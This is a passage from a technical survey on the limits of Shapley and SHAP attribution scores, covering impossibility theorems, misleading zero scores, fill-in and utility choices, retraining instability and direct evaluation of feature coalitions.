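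These results don't show that one score per training example is enough. With 200 training and 2,000 validation examples, NASH uses 400,000 scores, one for each pair, and the value of each training example depends on which examples NASH has already selected. Even so, NASH can't distinguish OR from AND. The table gives the clients' scores for one validation example from each source, and the summed score at which the prediction becomes correct.

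| Validation example | Scores of clients 1, 2, 3 under both functions | Threshold, OR | Threshold, AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| From B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| From C | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the players are consistent and the scores are the same in both cases, so NASH makes the same choice for both functions. It values {1,3} above {1,2} by (1 − exp(−λ/2))², which is positive for every λ > 0. This is right under OR, where clients 1 and 2 have the same data, and wrong under AND, where each needs the other's data. Using the concave function F assumes that training examples overlap more often than they depend on each other. The experiments suggest that this assumption is reasonable for ordinary training data, but we can't confirm it for a new dataset from the scores alone.

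## What the scores say about a trained model

When people use attribution scores to explain a prediction, they lose information about the model before they compute any scores. The model takes inputs such as income or temperature, but the utility function records its output only for the 2^n combinations of known and missing features. People who read the scores often have a different kind of question, such as whether a slightly higher income would have changed a decision, or whether the model ignores a feature it should not use.

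### From a model to its utility function

Suppose a model f has one feature, the input is 1, and a reference value of 0 replaces the feature when it is missing. Then U(∅) = f(0) and U({1}) = f(1), so by efficiency the feature's score is f(1) − f(0). The table shows three such models, each linear between the listed points.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score | Effect of a small increase |
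|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −5 | Output rises |

Models A and B have the same utility function, so every attribution value, linear or not, gives them the same score. Yet a small increase in the feature has opposite effects on their outputs. Models A and C behave identically near the input, but their scores have opposite signs.

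This can happen without anyone designing a model to mislead. A model of electricity demand might predict high demand on cold days, because of heating, and on hot days, because of cooling, with the lowest demand at 18 °C. At 20 °C, the predicted demand is well below the yearly average, so temperature gets a negative score, even though the model would predict higher demand on a slightly warmer day.

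### An impossibility theorem for models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general. They use the hypothesis-testing set-up that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparing datasets, but apply it to hypotheses about a model's behaviour near an input x. The null hypothesis might be that a small increase in feature j lowers the output, and the alternative that it raises the output. They show that if the attribution method is complete and linear and the class of possible models is rich enough, no test that uses only the scores has a better combination of worst-case error rates than random guessing.

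Completeness is efficiency applied to a model, so the scores must add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline distribution, which supplies values for missing features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy this condition. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradient (its slope in each feature) along a straight line from a baseline input to x, then multiplies each feature's average slope by the change in that feature.

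Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in the Shapley axioms. It applies only to models without interactions, which have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

For such a model, feature j's score must depend only on its own part, fⱼ. Combined with completeness, this fixes the score:

scoreⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline distribution.

The definition places no condition on models with interactions. Because it asks for less, the theorem covers more attribution methods.

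#### The construction

The proof keeps the model the same near x and changes it elsewhere. The argument is short for a model without interactions, which is a sum of functions fⱼ of single features. Let b be a function of feature j that is zero near xⱼ and positive further away, and let B be its average over the baseline distribution. Replacing fⱼ with fⱼ + cb leaves the model unchanged near x but lowers feature j's score by cB. If B is positive, we can give the feature any score by choosing c. Doing this for every feature lets us produce any score vector.

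A model whose output rises with feature j near x can have the same score vector as one whose output falls. A test that uses only the scores therefore cannot distinguish the two models, so its two worst-case rates add up to at most 1, as in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

For the construction to work, the baseline distribution must give some probability to values outside the neighbourhood, since otherwise B is zero. The model class must also be flexible enough to change in one region while staying the same in another. Neural networks easily satisfy this, but linear models do not, because fixing a linear model's slope near x fixes it everywhere.

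Li and colleagues attribute this theorem, like the others, to linearity, but its conclusion also holds for the nonlinear values they propose. When a model has no interactions and missing features are filled in from the baseline distribution, the utility function is additive. Any method that scores each player in an additive utility function by that player's own weight then produces the score in the formula above. These methods include all semivalues, the p-norm values and the egalitarian least core, so the same construction applies to all of them.

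The theorem covers only the version of SHAP that draws missing features from the baseline distribution regardless of the known ones. Another version draws them from their distribution given the known features. In the correlated example from *Shapley Residuals*, this conditional version gives the features of x₁ + 3x₂ scores of 1 + α and 3 − α. Feature 1's score therefore includes credit for feature 2's part of the model, which violates the narrow definition of linearity. However, using the conditional version offers little protection, because the two versions coincide when the features are independent, and the construction then works again.

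### Ordinary models and the worst-case objection

As with data selection, one can object that real networks are not arbitrary. Training data constrain a network both near the input and far from it, and nobody trains a network to have a chosen score vector.

In an average-case result, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a simple class of polynomials. An example of our own shows how such error rates arise. Let f(t) = at + bt², where a and b are independent standard normal numbers, and let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1. At the input t = ½, the score is a/2 − b/12 and the slope is a + b. Both are weighted sums of the same two random numbers, so the probability that they have opposite signs is the angle between the weight vectors (1/2, −1/12) and (1, 1), divided by 180 degrees. The angle is about 54 degrees, so the score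 has the wrong sign about 30% of the time. The rate is 50% at t = 0 and about 17% at t = 1.

They also ran experiments on neural networks trained and retrained in ordinary ways, using two practical tasks. In the recourse task, a person wants to know whether changing a feature would move the prediction in the desired direction. In the spurious-feature task, an auditor wants to know whether the output depends on a feature that should not matter. They measured performance with ROC curves, which plot the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the score threshold varies. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

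The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often ran close to that diagonal. The comparison also included plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs at perturbed versions of the input. These two methods are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, and they did better on some of the tasks. This is unsurprising for very small changes, since the gradient is by definition the effect of such a change. The gradient can still be misleading about larger changes, for example if the output is flat at the input and rises steeply a little further away.

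The failures in the experiments did not depend on specially constructed models, which considerably weakens the objection for questions about behaviour near an input. The experiments did not test the ranking of feature subsets, so they provide less evidence about it. The work on data selection shows that scores that fail at one task can be useful for another.

### When a score of zero does not mean irrelevance

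A feature can influence a prediction and still have a score of zero, although people often read zero as a sign of no influence. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a two-feature model in which the feature that influences the prediction scores zero and the feature with no influence gets a nonzero score. Each feature is 0 or 1, all four inputs are equally likely, and the prediction to explain is at (1, 1).

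| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If feature 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is, so the prediction can change only if feature 1 changes. Averaging over the missing features gives U(∅) = 3/4, U({1}) = 1, U({2}) = 5/4 and U({1,2}) = 1. Feature 1 adds 1/4 when it joins first and −1/4 when it joins second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its score is 1/4.

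Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction and from which none can be dropped. Here the only such set is {1}, so feature 1 is relevant, yet it scores zero while the irrelevant feature does not. They show that for every number of features from four upwards, some Boolean classifier gives an irrelevant feature the highest absolute score. Similar failures occur in regression models whose output changes at a limited rate and in infinitely differentiable models, so requiring a smooth model does not prevent them.

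How serious this is depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Feature 2 affects the output when feature 1 is 0, and the Shapley value includes that situation because it averages over cases in which feature 1 is unknown. The score is a correct average of marginal contributions, but it doesn't show which features guarantee the prediction.

#### Changing the utility function

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) propose a repair that keeps the Shapley value but replaces the utility function. Their main version sets U(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees a similar output, and 0 otherwise. "Similar" means the same class for a classifier and an output within some tolerance for a regression model. With a tolerance of 1/4, the example above has U({1}) = U({1,2}) = 1 and U(∅) = U({2}) = 0, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. They prove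 that with this utility function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

The new scores can be harder to compute. For some Boolean circuits, ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time but the new ones are NP-hard. Another version needs less computation and uses the probability of a similar output instead of requiring a guarantee. On six small decision trees from earlier work, the standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified tool never did. But this version has no general guarantee, because ordinary SHAP scores can mislead even for Boolean classifiers. *The Explanation Game* (2025) covers an implementation of the guaranteed version.

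The repair settles what a zero means, but the scores still cannot guarantee a correct ranking of feature subsets. For example, suppose one Boolean model outputs 1 only if both of its features are 1, and another outputs 1 if either is. At the input (1, 1), the repaired scores are (½, ½) for both models. Knowing that feature 1 is 1 guarantees the second model's prediction but not the first's, and one cannot tell from the scores which model one has.

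#### Zero scores across a whole dataset

A feature may be unsafe to discard even if its score is zero at every data point. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example in which the data lie on a ring in two dimensions and the model clearly depends on feature 1, but feature 1's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring. The usual way of filling in missing features combines values from different data points, which creates inputs off the ring. The model's behaviour at those inputs can cancel feature 1's contributions on the ring.

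They solve this by computing the scores at such combined inputs too. They define the extended support as the set of all inputs that combine observed values of each feature, chosen independently. A feature has a SHAP value of zero throughout the extended support exactly when the model does not depend on it there. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where feature 1 scores 0 at (1, 1) but ½ at (1, 0).

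In practice, scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also consider small scores. Suppose a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1. If a feature's average absolute SHAP value is at most ε over the extended distribution, some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. Shuffling each column of the data separately gives samples from this distribution.

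The bound is informative only if the scores are very small. Always predicting ½ gives a mean squared error of at most 1/4, so d²ε must be below 1/4. With 20 features, the average score must therefore be below 0.000625. The bound also covers only the average error on the shuffled data, so the approximation could still be poor on a rare kind of real input.

### Other reasons why scores vary

Utility functions that differ by an element of the null space have the same score vector. Several other problems can give a single prediction or dataset more than one score vector. These problems need separate remedies, and solving all of them would still leave OR and AND with equal scores.

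#### Filling in missing features

Suppose a model's output is x₁, and feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1 in the data. Both have mean zero, and the input is (1, 1). If we fill in a missing feature 1 without regard to feature 2, then U({2}) = 0 and the scores are (1, 0), which describe which features the model uses. If we instead use the conditional distribution, knowing feature 2 reveals feature 1, so U({2}) = 1 and the scores are (½, ½). These scores describe which features are informative about the output, so feature 2 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

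*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that as one feature becomes a copy of another, their SHAP scores need not become interchangeable. Whether they do depends on the rule for filling in missing values, so a score reported without that rule is incomplete.

An attribution score describes the model, not the process that generated the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that Shapley values, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise, and a second measures only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a non-zero score, although its reading alone reveals nothing about the signal. The score correctly reflects the model's use of the second sensor, but a scientist would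 be wrong to take it as evidence of a link between that sensor and the signal.

#### Choosing the utility

In data valuation, the utility function must give a value to every subset of the training data, including subsets too small for the usual training method. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, describe an analyst who fits an ordinary least-squares regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the method has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a regularised regression for those subsets or treat them as worthless. Both options are defensible and neither changes the final model, but the choice between them can change the value of each record. Diehl and Wilson also note that one software package ignores subsets of fewer than five records by default.

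If we decide that a single client has too little data to train a model and set the utility of every single-client coalition to zero, the Shapley scores for the OR function change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (5/18, 5/18, 4/9). Client 3's share rises by a third, although the model trained on everyone's data is the same. For the AND function, the same decision lowers client 3's share from 1/3 to 2/9.

Someone who wants to favour a particular client can therefore try several defensible utilities and report the one that suits that client best. Diehl and Wilson show that algorithms can do this search with fairly little computation. Even an honest analyst has no clear principle for choosing among the utilities. Reporting the scores under several utilities would at least show how much they depend on the choice.

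#### Retraining with correlated features

Two models can fit the same data equally well but use correlated features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and does not refer to the total of the scores. Their proof uses two features that play symmetric roles in the data. Some good models rely more on the first and others more on the second, so a single strict order cannot be faithful to both kinds of model.

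In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. For a pair of symmetric features, retraining with a new random seed can reverse their order half the time. A lender who has to state the main reason for rejecting an applicant might name income after one training run and the debt-to-income ratio after another. *Signal or noise?* reports a similar problem in neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52.

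Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models, which reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%. They also recommend reporting ties where features are symmetric. Their formula for the number of models needed to order two features is 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average gap between the features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If σ is twice Δ, this gives 11 models.

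Averaging Shapley scores across models makes the ranking stable but does not remove the null space. Because Shapley scores are linear, the averaged scores are the scores of the models' average utility function, and as many other functions share them as share a single model's scores. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what one can infer from methods that are complete and linear. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a proof that no method can have both properties, but SHAP does.

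#### Sampling error

Estimating scores from a sample of coalitions adds random error. In the OR function, feature 1 contributes 2/3 in half of the joining orders and nothing in the other half, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 1/3. Averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of about 0.033, and averaging over 400 halves it. Two features with equal true scores will therefore nearly always get different estimates, and a reader without error bars may take the resulting ranking seriously.

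More computation reduces this error, unlike the other problems above. KernelSHAP, the most popular estimation method, fits a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove directly for KernelSHAP a version of their result on discarding features, so this version does not require the estimates to be close to the true SHAP values. The bound includes an extra term for how far the estimates are from the values KernelSHAP approaches with more data.

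### What a reader can infer

A Shapley score is a weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions under a stated utility function. The scores add up to U(N) − U(∅), so for SHAP a positive total means the prediction is above the average prediction. A feature with a nonzero exact score changes the utility of at least one coalition. If feature j scores higher than feature i, replacing i with j raises the utility of at least one coalition, and raises utility on average under the Shapley weights.

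These conclusions are about utilities, and what they imply about the model depends on how missing features are filled in. If the fill-in ignores the known features, a non-zero score implies that the model's output depends on the feature for at least some inputs. If the fill-in is conditional on the known features, a feature the model ignores can also get a non-zero score, as the copied feature does.

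We cannot work out the effect of removing a particular group of features from their Shapley scores alone. The table compares the sum of each group's scores with the fall in utility when we remove that group from the full coalition.

| Group removed | Sum of scores | Loss, OR | Loss, AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1,2} | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| {1,3} | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

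The sum is right for {3} and {1,2}, but for {1} and {1,3} it is too high under OR and too low under AND. The scores don't indicate which rows to trust.

A feature's Shapley score can even have the opposite sign from its effect in the full input. Nagarajan and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which every dog and some of the cats had a red marker. They treated the marker as one player and measured its average contribution to the "cat" score as more of the image became visible. The contribution fell almost linearly. If such a contribution falls linearly from 3 with nothing else visible to −1 with the whole image visible, the marker's Shapley score is the midpoint, +1, but removing the marker from the full image would raise the "cat" score by 1.

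Interaction indices and Shapley residuals make stronger conclusions possible, but both require knowledge of the utilities beyond the n scores.

### Evaluating the coalitions directly

Anyone who can run the model can compare two coalitions by computing their utilities. The utilities of {1,2} and {1,3} are 2/3 and 1 under the OR function, and 2/3 and 1/3 under the AND function. For either function, this comparison takes two evaluations. The Shapley scores cannot determine the order, even though computing them exactly requires evaluating all seven non-empty coalitions.

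Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once a question about a model's behaviour near an input is made precise, repeatedly querying the model can answer it better than more complex attribution methods. To find out whether a small rise in income could change a decision, for example, one can query the model with random incomes in the relevant range. If a tenth of the incomes in that range would change the decision, 44 queries have less than a 1% chance of missing all of them.

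Direct evaluation can also identify the best coalition when there are few enough candidates. Ten features form 252 coalitions of size five, far fewer than the 1,024 utilities that exact Shapley values generally require. Twenty features form 15,504 coalitions of that size, which may be too many if each evaluation means training a model. Scores, perhaps from several attribution methods, can then help to produce a shortlist for direct evaluation. This finds the best coalition on the shortlist, although a better one may exist outside it.

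To compare two sets of passages with a language model, one keeps the original response fixed, gives the model each set in turn, and compares the probabilities it assigns to that response. Each set takes only one pass through the network because the model doesn't have to write anything new. Cohen-Wang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues check attribution methods in a similar way, by removing the selected parts of the input and measuring the change in the model's output. One can use the same measurement to choose between two specific sets of sentences, such as two near-duplicates and a pair that provides different facts.

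The answer still depends on the choice of utility. Deleting a sentence may give a different result from replacing it with neutral text, and a probability measured for one response may not carry over to another. If missing features are filled in at random, each utility is an average with sampling error. Using the same random values for both coalitions can reduce the error in their comparison. A retrained model may also behave differently. But the null space doesn't affect these evaluations, so running more of them makes the comparison more certain.
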